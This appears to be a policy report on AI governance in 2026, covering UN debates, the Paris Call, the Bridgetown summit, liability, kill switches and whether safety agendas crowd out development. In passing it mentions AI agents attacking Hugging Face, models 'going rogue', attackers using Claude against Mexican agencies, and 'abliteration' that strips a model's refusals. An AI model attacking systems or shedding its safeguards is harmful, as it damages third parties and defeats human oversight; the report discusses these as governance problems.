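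Argentina's President Milei objected to control by any government, including his own. He said that letting governments control AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". Pakistan, by contrast, fears that foreign companies and governments will hold that power. Milei promised not to regulate pre-emptively and offered companies tax incentives and limited liability when they operate with AI agents.

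Limited liability can mean only that investors risk no more than they put in, as in any ordinary company. If Argentina also capped the damages a company has to pay, the company would have less reason to spend on safety. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of doing $50 million of damage to other people. The expected damage is $1 million a year, so a company that must pay in full would buy a $500,000 safeguard that removes the danger. If the law caps damages at $5 million, the company expects to pay only $100,000 a year and won't buy the safeguard. Argentina might still win the investment, but its citizens would subsidise it by bearing the other $900,000 a year in expected damage.

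India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem, including its models and how it deploys them. That right is compatible with testing before release but not with a worldwide ceiling on training runs, and India would lose more from a ceiling than almost any other country without a frontier lab. Jaishankar also said that AI would be "very much part of our partnership agenda with the global South", so India spoke partly as a future supplier. The right to build a large model is of little use to a country that cannot pay for one, unless India or somebody else shares theirs.

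Other governments asked mainly for access and did not take sides on control. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, wanted technology transfer, skills and affordable access. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that nobody would miss out on AI's basic benefits.

### Two vetoes in the Security Council

At the Security Council session on 23 September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, urged governments, including some without frontier labs, to cooperate in managing AI. The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries must not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or simply receive standards they had too little part in writing.

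Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the UN debate, counted 128 delegations that had raised AI. But Dunya News also reported that President Trump had dismissed concern about AI risks as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy".

The Security Council could in principle do far more about AI than the General Assembly, because it can impose duties on every UN member. Bahrain, Congo and Pakistan held elected seats on the 15-member Council in 2026, but the United States and China have permanent seats and can veto any decision. The Council therefore cannot bind the governments that host the labs unless both agree. It could more easily bind other countries, for example by ordering them not to host unlicensed training runs.

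The Council set a precedent in 2004 when it ordered every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Pakistan, which then held an elected seat, questioned the Council's right to legislate for the world but voted in favour. A similar resolution on AI could improve safety and still be what Dar feared, because the countries with vetoes would write it.

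### What minerals can buy

Congo and South Africa reminded the Assembly that AI depends on their minerals. Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, connected AI infrastructure with critical minerals such as cobalt, which battery makers use. South Africa's Lamola linked Africa's minerals, and their "beneficiation" (processing ore at home instead of exporting it raw), to the continent's claim to a role in setting the rules. In Jahangir and Hendrix's account, neither threatened to cut off supplies.

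Congo would find it hard to carry out a threat to cut tantalum supply alone. It mines 52 per cent of the world's tantalum, so cutting its output by a quarter would remove 13 per cent of the supply, which Rwanda and Nigeria could replace by producing roughly 40 per cent more. Together the three countries mine 84 per cent and would make a formidable cartel. But Congo has long accused Rwanda of backing rebels on its territory and taking its minerals, and Nigeria has just said publicly that it doesn't want fear to hold AI back.

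Even a successful embargo would be a poor way to make labs safer. It would take months to slow construction of new data centres and would not affect chips already running. It would also cost Congo export income it badly needs, while buyers with stockpiles could wait.

Minerals are better suited to bargaining for side benefits. A server contains very little tantalum, so its maker would pay much more for the metal rather than do without it. The United States is also seeking mineral suppliers to reduce its dependence on China. In return for long-term contracts, Congo could ask for a refinery, electricity or computing time, which buyers can provide without changing how they build AI. This is close to what Lamola asked for. A processing plant would also shift some leverage to Africa from China, whose refiners now do much of this work.

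### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron hosted a smaller meeting. Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the leaders of eight states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom), along with the US Treasury Secretary, the UN, the OECD and seven AI companies. The resulting declaration is weaker on outside testing than the September call.

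| | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| States | 20 at launch, with the European Commission | 9 |
| Signatories from the South and its edges | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Bahrain, Sierra Leone |
| AI companies | None | 10 |
| Outside testing of models | Independent evaluation, with testing "mandatory" before release | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
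| Help for other regions | Governments should "ensure" access to expertise and evaluation | Existing networks "can play" a role in making results accessible |
| International body | Explore creating one | None, though signatories will explore a cooperation mechanism for incidents |

The first published list of signatories, from the Prime Minister of Canada, had six states. The later list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine are France and the eight states whose leaders took part. Kenya and South Africa did not take part, so their absence from the list is not evidence that they objected to the text.

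Sierra Leone was the only African signatory. It had hosted the West African conference on autonomous weapons in 2024, so its government already had some experience negotiating limits on AI. All ten companies come from the United States, Canada, Europe or Japan.

Signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and set up a public store of testing tools. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to provide a way to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies will work on sharing early warnings, and whistleblowers are to have confidential channels.

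The public store could be the most useful part for a country like Kenya, whose testers helped produce results that don't name the models. Standard reports would let a ministry compare products, if developers let the reports name their products. Small testing teams could also add their own languages to the tools.

Governments also recognised that their laws should make clear who is responsible when AI does large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". This comes closer to compensation than anything in the September text. Such laws could give people harmed by a foreign model an enforceable claim, which flood victims in Nepal don't have against the countries that warmed the climate. But recognising the need for these laws doesn't give victims any rights, and the same sentence also lists legal certainty for AI companies as an aim.

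Two other passages matter for poorer countries. Developers acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", altering a downloaded model so that it stops refusing requests, but wanted to preserve the benefits of openly released models. Those models are the cheapest way for many countries to use AI without depending on a foreign company's servers. The signatories left out the September promise about the access gap and wrote only that AI should be "widely available to all".

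US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak, and that it contains no shared limits on risk. A lab can therefore meet every commitment in it and still decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

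### Selling only what has passed the test

Governments could enforce the Paris principles by allowing companies to sell frontier models in their countries only after independent evaluation. A country or bloc with a large market can do this alone. The European Union already requires some developers to get independent evaluations, and companies comply because they want European customers.

A country with a small market may lose a product by requiring its own evaluation. Suppose a developer earns $1 million a year in profit from Sierra Leone, and an evaluation to Sierra Leone's specification costs $5 million a year. The developer would rather leave, and Sierra Leone's clinics might turn to an untested model that anyone can download. If ten such countries accepted one shared evaluation, the developer would earn $10 million a year in profit from them and would pay for the test.

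Sierra Leone could also accept a test that the developer has already passed for Europe, which would cost the company almost nothing. The Paris text allows this because it refers to standards "established or recognized" by national authorities, and a government with only a few technical staff can recognise a standard it couldn't have written itself. But Europe's evaluators have little reason to test a model in Krio, the language most Sierra Leoneans share. Sierra Leone would do better to recognise the European test only if the developer adds one in Krio, which native speakers could check in a few weeks.

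Market conditions could also disadvantage the countries that Pakistan spoke for. If the large markets extended the principles from frontier developers to everyone, an Indian or Kenyan company would need the same certificate to sell in Paris or Toronto, and could face the extra 20 per cent on a $10 million model. It would need a nearby laboratory whose results those markets accept. The Paris signatories said that existing networks could make test results more comparable across regions, but they didn't promise to accept one another's results or Kenya's.

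## Barbados and the Bridgetown summit on AI safety, November 2026

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and no company that trains frontier models. On 23 November 2026, two weeks after the Paris meeting, its government and the UN held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) reported the plan to Barbadians on 31 October.

### What Barbados brought from climate finance

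Prime Minister Mia Mottley is better known abroad for her work on finance than on technology. In 2022 her government launched the Bridgetown Initiative, a plan to change how international lenders treat countries that face climate disasters. She wanted development banks to lend governments $1 trillion more and lenders to let countries pause debt payments after a disaster.

Barbados had already tried the pause. When it renegotiated its debts in 2018 and 2019, it included a clause that lets it postpone payments for up to two years after a serious natural disaster. Interest keeps building up, so a $50 million payment at 6 per cent becomes

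50 × 1.06² ≈ $56 million

two years later. The lender loses little, and the government has $50 million in hand when it needs to rebuild roads. Grenada used a similar clause after Hurricane Beryl in 2024. It didn't have to wait for a fund's board to act, whereas Nepal was still waiting for its flood money three months after the disaster. The World Bank has offered pauses to small states since 2023.

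Mottley's reputation from this campaign probably did more to bring the summit to Barbados than anything in the country's technology sector. When the British prime minister met Mottley three weeks before the summit, they talked about climate and debt, according to the Prime Minister's Office (*PM meeting with Prime Minister Mottley of Barbados*, 2026). Barbados also had no AI industry to promote, unlike France and India when they hosted, and neither Washington nor Beijing had reason to see it as the other's ally.

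### Who came, and what they left out

The UN expected about 150 participants, some of them online, including ministers from Finland and Norway, a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts and heads of AI safety institutes. More than 250 took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. President Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent video messages.

Global Issues reported that the organisers planned no negotiated text and kept military uses of AI off the agenda. These choices made the meeting easier to hold at short notice and easier for rival powers to attend. They also meant no government had to commit to anything.

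One of the roundtables covered access, inclusion and languages. Smith told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster in the Global South. His second point is partly a sales pitch, since Microsoft sells AI, though many ministers from developing countries make the same argument.

Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models, which 32 states had signed by then. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that the Finnish ministry summarised the main message as human-centred, well-governed development with more evenly shared benefits.

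### The Call to Action and the regional chip pools

The summit itself produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). It includes no signatures or funding amounts.

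Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models. Xinhua reported this proposal separately from the Call, so it may have less backing than the Call does.

Sharing chips makes sense for small states because none of them would keep a large set busy alone. A pool of 512 Nvidia H100s would cost about $16 million at 2025 prices. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, the chips could train the modest African-language model described earlier, which needs 8.4 × 10²² operations, in under five days. One ministry might train such a model once a year, while fifteen ministries and their universities could use the chips for much of the year.

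With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw about 0.7 megawatts, and at 30 US cents a kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost about $1.9 million a year. Over five years, that would add more than half the price of the chips, which would be out of date by then. If donors paid only for the hardware, the members would have to cover the other costs. They would also have to agree on who gets priority and what happens if a hurricane cuts the host's power. Under the strictest treaty proposals, which allow only 16 such chips outside monitored sites, a regional pool would need inspectors too.

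### A framework within a year

At the summit, António Guterres also asked UN members to develop, "within the next year", a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). In the UN News account carried by allAfrica (2026), he asked them to "begin discussions" on one, which is much easier to achieve by November 2027.

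Guterres listed six parts. Existing law largely determines who would have to act on each.

| Part of the framework | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | Governments to agree on them, labs to apply them |
| Common approaches to testing | Safety institutes, whose network has already published guidance |
| Clear safeguards and standards | Standards bodies and national regulators |
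| Basic transparency requirements | Governments that host labs or control large markets |
| Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models | Labs, unless a government with power over them forces them to admit evaluators |
| Support so that every country can apply the rest | Donors |

He also wanted governments to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, and to use comparable assessments and the same terms.

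Gill, the UN's technology envoy, rejected the labels "treaty" and "regulation" because countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems. The UN also has no authority to punish AI companies. Avoiding both words is politically convenient because the United States rejects global governance of AI. But its standards agency published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, so that approach is at least familiar in Washington.

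The fifth item on the list doesn't fit the label well. An evaluator needs the lab's consent or a legal order to inspect an unreleased model, and a template for national rules doesn't give a country without labs either one.

Non-binding standards can still have harsh effects. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that fights money laundering, issues recommendations that bind nobody. But it publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and foreign banks treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Barbados was on the list from 2020 to 2024. If buyers and investors started to judge countries by the AI framework, Barbados could come under pressure sooner than a lab in California. The promise of support therefore matters to small states as much as the rules for labs do.

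A year is a short time for this work, since the UN took eleven months to design its scientific panel and dialogue after world leaders had agreed to create them, and no such agreement exists on the framework. Guterres was due to leave office five weeks after the summit, and governments had not yet chosen his successor. But much of the framework's content exists. Rebecca Finlay, who helped lead the UN dialogue's work on safe AI, argued in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the roadmap is "already in our hands".

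### Testing a model before and after it goes on sale

Mottley wanted countries to be free to develop AI, test it and use it as they see fit, Xinhua reported. A country that buys its models would want to test them before and after release.

On its own, Barbados cannot get access to models before their release. No contract exists at that stage, and Barbadian law doesn't apply to a laboratory in San Francisco. Even Kenya, after years of joint testing, had no early access to the models in those tests. At the summit Macron argued that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition of access to markets, but Barbados, like Sierra Leone, is too small a market to impose such a condition alone. CARICOM, the Caribbean bloc, has about 19 million people, but well over half of them live in Haiti, where few can afford AI products.

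The region already has a working system for medicines. When a company wants to sell a drug, the Caribbean Public Health Agency can check that it is the same product a trusted foreign regulator approved, then recommend it to CARICOM governments. The agency repeats little of the original work, so the company has little reason not to apply. A regional office could handle AI models the same way, and no country would need its own laboratory.

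Testing after release is easier. Anyone can buy access to a model, but many companies' terms forbid customers to try to get past its safeguards, which safety testers need to do. Developers also update models often, so a result can go out of date within weeks. A government customer could ask for written permission to probe the model and notice of important changes. Both are small concessions for the seller, so Barbados could probably get them without other countries' help.

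### A test in Bajan

Guterres cited the UN panel's findings on language gaps and said the summit could help every country check how AI systems behave locally. In Barbados, that would include checking how they handle Bajan, the English-based creole that most people speak alongside standard English. A model may seem to understand Bajan because the words look familiar, but still misread a sentence about a medical symptom.

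Barbados could run this test, since a checker would need about 58 hours to check one model's answers to the safety institutes' prompts. It would not need a new law, because the purchase contract could set a pass mark and let the ministry withhold the last payment until the system reaches it.

This works best when a local supplier has built a chatbot on top of a foreign model, because the supplier can add filters and better instructions. If the weakness comes from the model's training, only the developer can correct it, and the developer will care more if Jamaica, Guyana and Trinidad and Tobago report similar failures in their creoles. Neighbouring governments could share the prompts and marking rules, though each would still need speakers of its own creole.

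### When a lab's agent attacks a bank

During Mottley's public conversation with Guterres, the moderator raised the case of an AI agent that hacks a Barbadian bank. Mottley agreed that the lab behind the agent should have to pay, allAfrica reported. The case was only partly hypothetical, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier. However, Barbadian regulators have found no measurable evidence that AI currently threatens the country's financial system as a whole (Joseph, 2026, *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds*).

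The bank may never have bought anything from the lab, so a contract would not help much and the bank would need to sue. It would have to show whose agent broke in, but the lab holds most of the records. Under ordinary negligence law, the bank would also have to show that the lab was careless, which again depends on the lab's internal documents. Barbados could remove this second requirement with a strict liability law, under which the lab pays for damage its agents cause even if it took reasonable care. Barbados could also require labs to hand over the relevant logs, although a foreign company might refuse.

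Barbadian courts can generally hear a claim against a foreign AI lab when the damage happened in Barbados. If the lab has no property there, the claimant has to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. California's courts enforce many foreign awards of compensation, but the state's law on foreign judgments excludes fines. A right for victims to claim damages is therefore more useful to a small country than a power for its regulator to impose fines.

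A legally sound claim may cost too much to pursue. Suppose an agent steals $2 million from the bank, and a lawsuit in California costs $1.5 million with an even chance of success. The bank would spend $1.5 million to win $1 million on average, so it wouldn't sue. If the agent took $2 million from each of five Caribbean banks, they could sue together for $10 million. With the same odds and a total cost of $2 million, they would win $5 million on average.

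The labs' home governments could make this easier. IBTimes UK's *AI CEOs Can Already Face Legal Liability for Dangerous or 'Unvetted' Systems* (2026) reported that Lina Khan, a former head of the US consumer protection agency, thinks existing American law can be used to hold AI companies accountable. California sued OpenAI a week before the Bridgetown summit, alleging that it lacked proper safeguards. But American authorities mainly protect people in America, so a Barbadian bank would still need its own right to sue.

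Caribbean governments could also insure themselves against AI attacks. Since 2007 they have shared a hurricane insurance fund that pays within two weeks once measurements of the storm reach an agreed level. They could set up a similar fund and ask labs to pay the premiums as a condition of selling in the region. The hard part would be agreeing on what triggers a payment, because wind speed is much easier to measure than an AI attack.

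### The power to say "No more"

The moderator also asked whether the government of Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a lab's models in an emergency. Mottley again said yes, and added that it had to be "a condition of the sale". She was describing a buyer's right to stop using the models, which is narrower than the term "kill switch" suggests.

Legislators in several countries want AI kill switches, but Frazier (2026) points out in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when. A ministry might disconnect a model from its own systems, a government might block it nationwide, or someone might shut it down worldwide, and these actions need different laws.

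Barbados could use a contract to secure, on its own, the power to disconnect its systems. The contract would have to let the government stop using a system immediately without paying for the unused years, recover its data and switch to another system. Having another system to switch to costs money, but without one, a hospital that depends on the model would not dare to switch it off.

To block a model nationwide, parliament would need to give a minister or regulator emergency powers over internet providers and companies. It could pass that law on its own, but determined users could get around the block, and nobody can remotely disable a model that people have already downloaded. The central bank could go further with banks by making a working cut-off a condition of their licences. Foreign groups own most of the large banks in Barbados and often choose their technology elsewhere, so it would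 be better for Caribbean bank supervisors to set the same rule together.

Only the developer or the government of its home country can reliably shut down a model everywhere. In July 2026 American lawmakers proposed giving the US government the power to order dangerous AI tools turned off, according to Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Barbados could ask for the power to trigger such an order, but it has no leverage to insist.

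Even Britain, a far larger customer, has hesitated. Members of the House of Lords asked for an AI kill switch in September (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government rejected the idea within two weeks (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). At the end of the month, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for one anyway (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

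Mottley endorsed two powers, a cut-off and liability, which protect against different dangers. A cut-off helps when a system inside the country malfunctions, but an agent running on servers abroad could still attack Barbados's banks even if the country disconnected every model it had bought. Liability helps when the harm comes from outside.

### Why Mottley will not separate safety from inclusion

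Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. The four demands support her argument, since Barbados would need people who can write a test in Bajan, read an incident log or run a hospital without its usual software. These are largely the skills that developing countries request as capacity building. In September, the Bahamian minister Sebastian Bastian had similarly warned that access to technology would mean little without the capacity to use and sustain it, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026).

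Richer countries have a selfish reason to agree. Attackers often work through poorly defended computers in third countries, so a bank in London is a little safer if servers in Bridgetown are secure.

The argument is weaker for access alone. A country that adopts AI quickly in its banks and clinics has more to lose when a model fails, and cheap access does not by itself prepare it for that. Skilled staff can serve both access and safety, but only if somebody assigns them to safety work. A regional chip pool could run only business software and never test a model.

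### A call that nobody signed

Al Jazeera's report on the summit, which the Grenada Chronicle carried, judged international regulation distant while the United States and China compete for the lead. Tanner and colleagues had described a widening divide between the two after the summer's meetings. The Bridgetown Call includes no request for either country to restrain its labs, as far as the published accounts show. Because nobody signed it, it binds no one, and a minister who wants more money for AI skills cannot point to a donor that owes it. The Belén Communiqué on autonomous weapons was not binding either, but more than 30 governments backed it, and campaigners could ask each of them to vote accordingly.

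Barbados's earlier campaign, the Bridgetown Initiative, gives some idea of what to expect. It was not binding when Mottley launched it. Lenders have since adopted its pause on debt payments, which costs them little and can be copied from one lender to another. Development banks have added far less than the $1 trillion in new lending that Mottley wanted. If AI follows the same pattern, cut-off clauses and permission to test will spread well before anyone pays for regional chip pools. Barbados could put both into its next software contract without waiting for the UN's framework.

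## Do safety agendas crowd out development priorities?

Many campaigners and some scholars disagree with Mia Mottley's view that safety and inclusion are inseparable. They think that governments preoccupied with dangerous AI neglect people whom AI already harms or never reaches. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on public debate about extreme risks, discusses a *Nature* editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Applied to developing countries, the argument is that talk of safety displaces access, jobs, rights and money.

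Something else may explain both the growth in talk of safety and the fall in aid, so the two trends alone don't show crowding out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this point about the claim that fear of extinction drives hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, which then made people more afraid.

Displacement could happen in four places, each of which allows a test:

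- In texts, agreements with more clauses on risk would have fewer or weaker clauses on access.
- In public attention, people who hear about catastrophic AI would care less about present harms.
- In budgets, money for safety would come out of money for skills, equipment and other help.
- In diplomacy, a focus on safety would leave poor countries fewer seats or use up their negotiators' time.

### The case that safety displaces development

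On 3 July 2026, days before the UN's Global Dialogue met in Geneva, two coalitions of campaign groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, issued a *Joint statement* to the participating governments. They wrote that American and Chinese companies control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity, and that communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water but have no say in what the companies build. They argued that the many summits on AI governance have failed to tackle any of this.

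They asked governments for five things:

- an end to "AI extractivism", their term for taking resources from the South without a fair return
- the climate principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", applied to AI
- action against corporate impunity
- rules on data that produce global equity
- investment in public computing power for the whole world

The coalitions complain about several years of meetings on other subjects, so their claim is mainly about agendas and negotiating time. Their summary of the statement doesn't blame safety. Action against corporate impunity would also serve safety, since it would hold developers accountable for the damage they cause.

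Okolo and Raji come closer to explaining how displacement might work. In their account, Western governments and companies shape the main frameworks, and other countries must then adapt to rules that overlook their circumstances. Okolo and Raji want these countries to help create agreements instead of signing them "after they have been drafted".

The African Union's 2024 strategy on AI, an agenda that Africans wrote for themselves, sorts the risks into four groups. One covers environmental damage, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies. Another covers bias and misuse of personal data. A third includes unemployment, gender inequality and the gap in access to AI. The last covers threats to African values, including misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. The strategy counts lack of access to AI as a risk but has no separate group for losing control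 of a frontier model.

A government's circumstances largely explain how much priority it gives AI safety. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet. A minister in a country where most people are offline has good reason to worry less about the next frontier AI model than a British minister does.

### The case that safety makes development possible

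*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) argues that countries adopt a technology when people trust it. Its main example is M-PESA, the Kenyan service for sending money by mobile phone. According to the paper, M-PESA's security and institutional backing reassured users, who then adopted it in large numbers.

Wiaterek and colleagues also give examples of the harm that neglecting risks can cause. A ransomware attack in 2022 hit more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and cost about 2.4 per cent of the country's yearly output. The Philippine government spent over $2 billion on a nuclear power station at Bataan that never operated, which Wiaterek and colleagues blame on inattention to local risks.

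The claim that cybercrime cost African countries 10 per cent of their output in 2021, or $4.12 billion, is wrong. African economies together produced more than $2 trillion that year, so $4.12 billion was less than 0.3 per cent of their output.

Kenya's central bank let the mobile money service M-PESA start in 2007, years before parliament passed a law on payment systems, and required the operator to keep customers' money in a trust account. The safeguard was inexpensive and addressed the danger customers cared about most. This is a good argument for specific protections in a clinic's chatbot or a bank's software, but it is weak evidence on whether Kenya's diplomats should spend their time negotiating training thresholds for frontier models.

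Campaigners could therefore accept all these examples and still complain about the summits. Costa Rica needed better defences for its ministries, and it could have built them without an international agreement on AI. Wiaterek and colleagues would answer that frontier models make such attacks easier, so a country's defences depend partly on what foreign labs release. The December 2025 attack on Mexican agencies, in which the attackers used Claude, supports their argument.

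Adan, a co-author of that commentary, had warned before Bletchley that early agreements could lock in a framing that would later put off other countries. Her example was rules about the spread of dangerous technology, which governments may see as a threat to their economic growth. The two sides largely agree that more countries should be included, though Adan wanted this so that safety rules would work, and Okolo and Raji want it so that the rules will be fair.

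Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "safety" covers. Wiaterek and colleagues include bias and disruption to jobs, and The Elders, the group of former leaders, also want AI safety broadened to cover social, political and economic effects. If safety includes jobs, a safety agenda can't crowd them out. But a broad definition can also hide neglect of jobs, because a government could hold ten meetings on bioweapons and none on jobs and still report ten meetings on safety. The tests below therefore define safety narrowly, as preventing or managing harm from AI systems, and count wider access, skills and equipment separately.

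### Counting the clauses

The table counts clauses in which signatories promise to do something or ask others to, with each action counted once. It leaves out clauses in which signatories only affirm, recognise, welcome or note something, general statements about what "must" happen, and promises that concern neither subject, such as continuing a dialogue. Requests for skills or equipment to manage harm go under "both". The last column counts clauses on access in which signatories only recognise, welcome or note something.

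| Text | Risk | Access | Both | Access, recognised, welcomed or noted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Finnish and Norwegian call, September 2026 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bridgetown summit, November 2026, as reported | 1 | 2 | 1 | Unknown |

The counts for the first three rows use the official versions from the UK government, India's Ministry of External Affairs and the President of the Republic of Finland. News accounts only summarise the Bridgetown Call to Action, so its row covers what Xinhua reported that participants requested at the summit: support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, stronger institutions to manage AI risks, investment in AI capacity, and regional pools of chips.

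Other readers would sort some clauses differently. The table omits a few Bletchley passages that mention benefits and safeguards together. It also omits the September call's condition about not widening the access gap, which limits the other demands but requires no action itself. For the access gap, the distinction would disappear under the African Union's definition of risk.

The main subject changed from risk at Bletchley to access in New Delhi. By this count, access displaced risk in New Delhi at least as thoroughly as risk had displaced access at Bletchley. But the New Delhi clauses on access use much weaker verbs than Bletchley's "resolve". The two that were counted only encourage joint work on skills and express a commitment to shared aspirations.

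Dropping safety did not bring firmer promises on access or more public money. Cost better explains why the commitments are missing. The Bletchley signatories mostly agreed to talk, share research and write their own policies, which costs little, while a serious promise on access means paying for chips, connections and teachers.

Four texts can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the host, since Britain wanted to talk about frontier risk and India wanted to talk about access. The Bridgetown row is the most useful because a developing country hosted a summit on safety. Participants there asked for access more often than for limits on models, so a safety summit does not have to exclude development.

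### What frightening headlines do to people

The best evidence on attention comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). One randomly assigned group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

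As intended, the frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, and 0.25 in the third, with 4,800 Americans that June. Participants did not become less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Their ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise could be chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests.

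That allowance matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true and each had a 5 per cent chance of looking true by accident, about 3.5 would look true (69 × 0.05).

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May 2024, the frightening headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance, was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 limit. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, which was indistinguishable from zero. The evidence against distraction is therefore fairly good for how capable people think AI is of doing harm, but less consistent for how much they think the harm would matter.

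In a University of Zurich press release about the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. The qualifier is appropriate because participants read five headlines once, while politicians and voters have had years of coverage.

The experiments also tested individuals, not institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that they leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It discusses them alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. The experimental findings and this argument could both be right, because a voter can worry about two things at once, while a summit has limited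 time for discussion.

Hoes and Gilardi recruited nobody in the Global South, and no one appears to have repeated their experiments there. The results might well differ in countries where many people see AI mainly as an opportunity. Frightening headlines could make Kenyans or Indians more cautious about using AI without making them less worried about bias. To test whether safety concerns crowd out development priorities, researchers would have to ask people in Lagos or Dhaka how they want their governments to divide money between AI skills, internet connections and protection from dangerous systems.

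### Comparing the budgets

Governments rarely report spending on AI safety and on AI capacity abroad in a form that allows comparison, but Britain is one of the few for which a rough comparison is possible. In 2023 it gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI safety institute. Its share of the AI programme for Africa that it announced at Bletchley was £38 million over several years. The institute's initial funding was therefore about two and a half times as large.

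This shows what the British government valued more, but not that funding the institute reduced funding for the African programme. The institute's money came from the science budget and the African programme's from the aid budget. In February 2025 Britain decided to reduce aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027, a cut of roughly £6 billion a year, and said it would spend the money on defence. Even if the institute's entire £100 million had come from the aid budget, it would equal less than 2 per cent of one year's cut.

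The United States renamed its AI safety institute and closed its aid agency in the same summer, so its move away from safety did not free any money for Africa.

Developing countries also ask for far more money than safety work costs. Okolo and Raji report that African governments' 2025 declaration on AI came with a proposed $60 billion fund to build infrastructure and make early investments in African companies less risky. That is more than 400 times the British institute's starting budget of about $130 million. Ten rounds of the African-language testing described earlier would cost a thousandth of the $3 billion that António Guterres wants for the UN's capacity fund.

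Safety could still take money from development without changing a donor's total aid. Suppose a donor has a $10 million programme that trains African software engineers, and it switches a quarter of the places to training in how to test frontier models. The donor may still report all the places as capacity building, but $2.5 million now serves a purpose that the recipients may not have chosen. If the recipients wanted testers, they have lost nothing. Nobody could tell whether they did unless donors published who chose the subjects.

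### Seats and negotiating time

Bletchley, the summit most focused on frontier risk, was also the smallest. Alanoca and Okolo count about 100 participants there and over 1,000 in Paris, and New Delhi was open to the public. The number of countries that signed rose from 28 at Bletchley to 57 in Paris and 90 in New Delhi as governments shifted their focus towards access.

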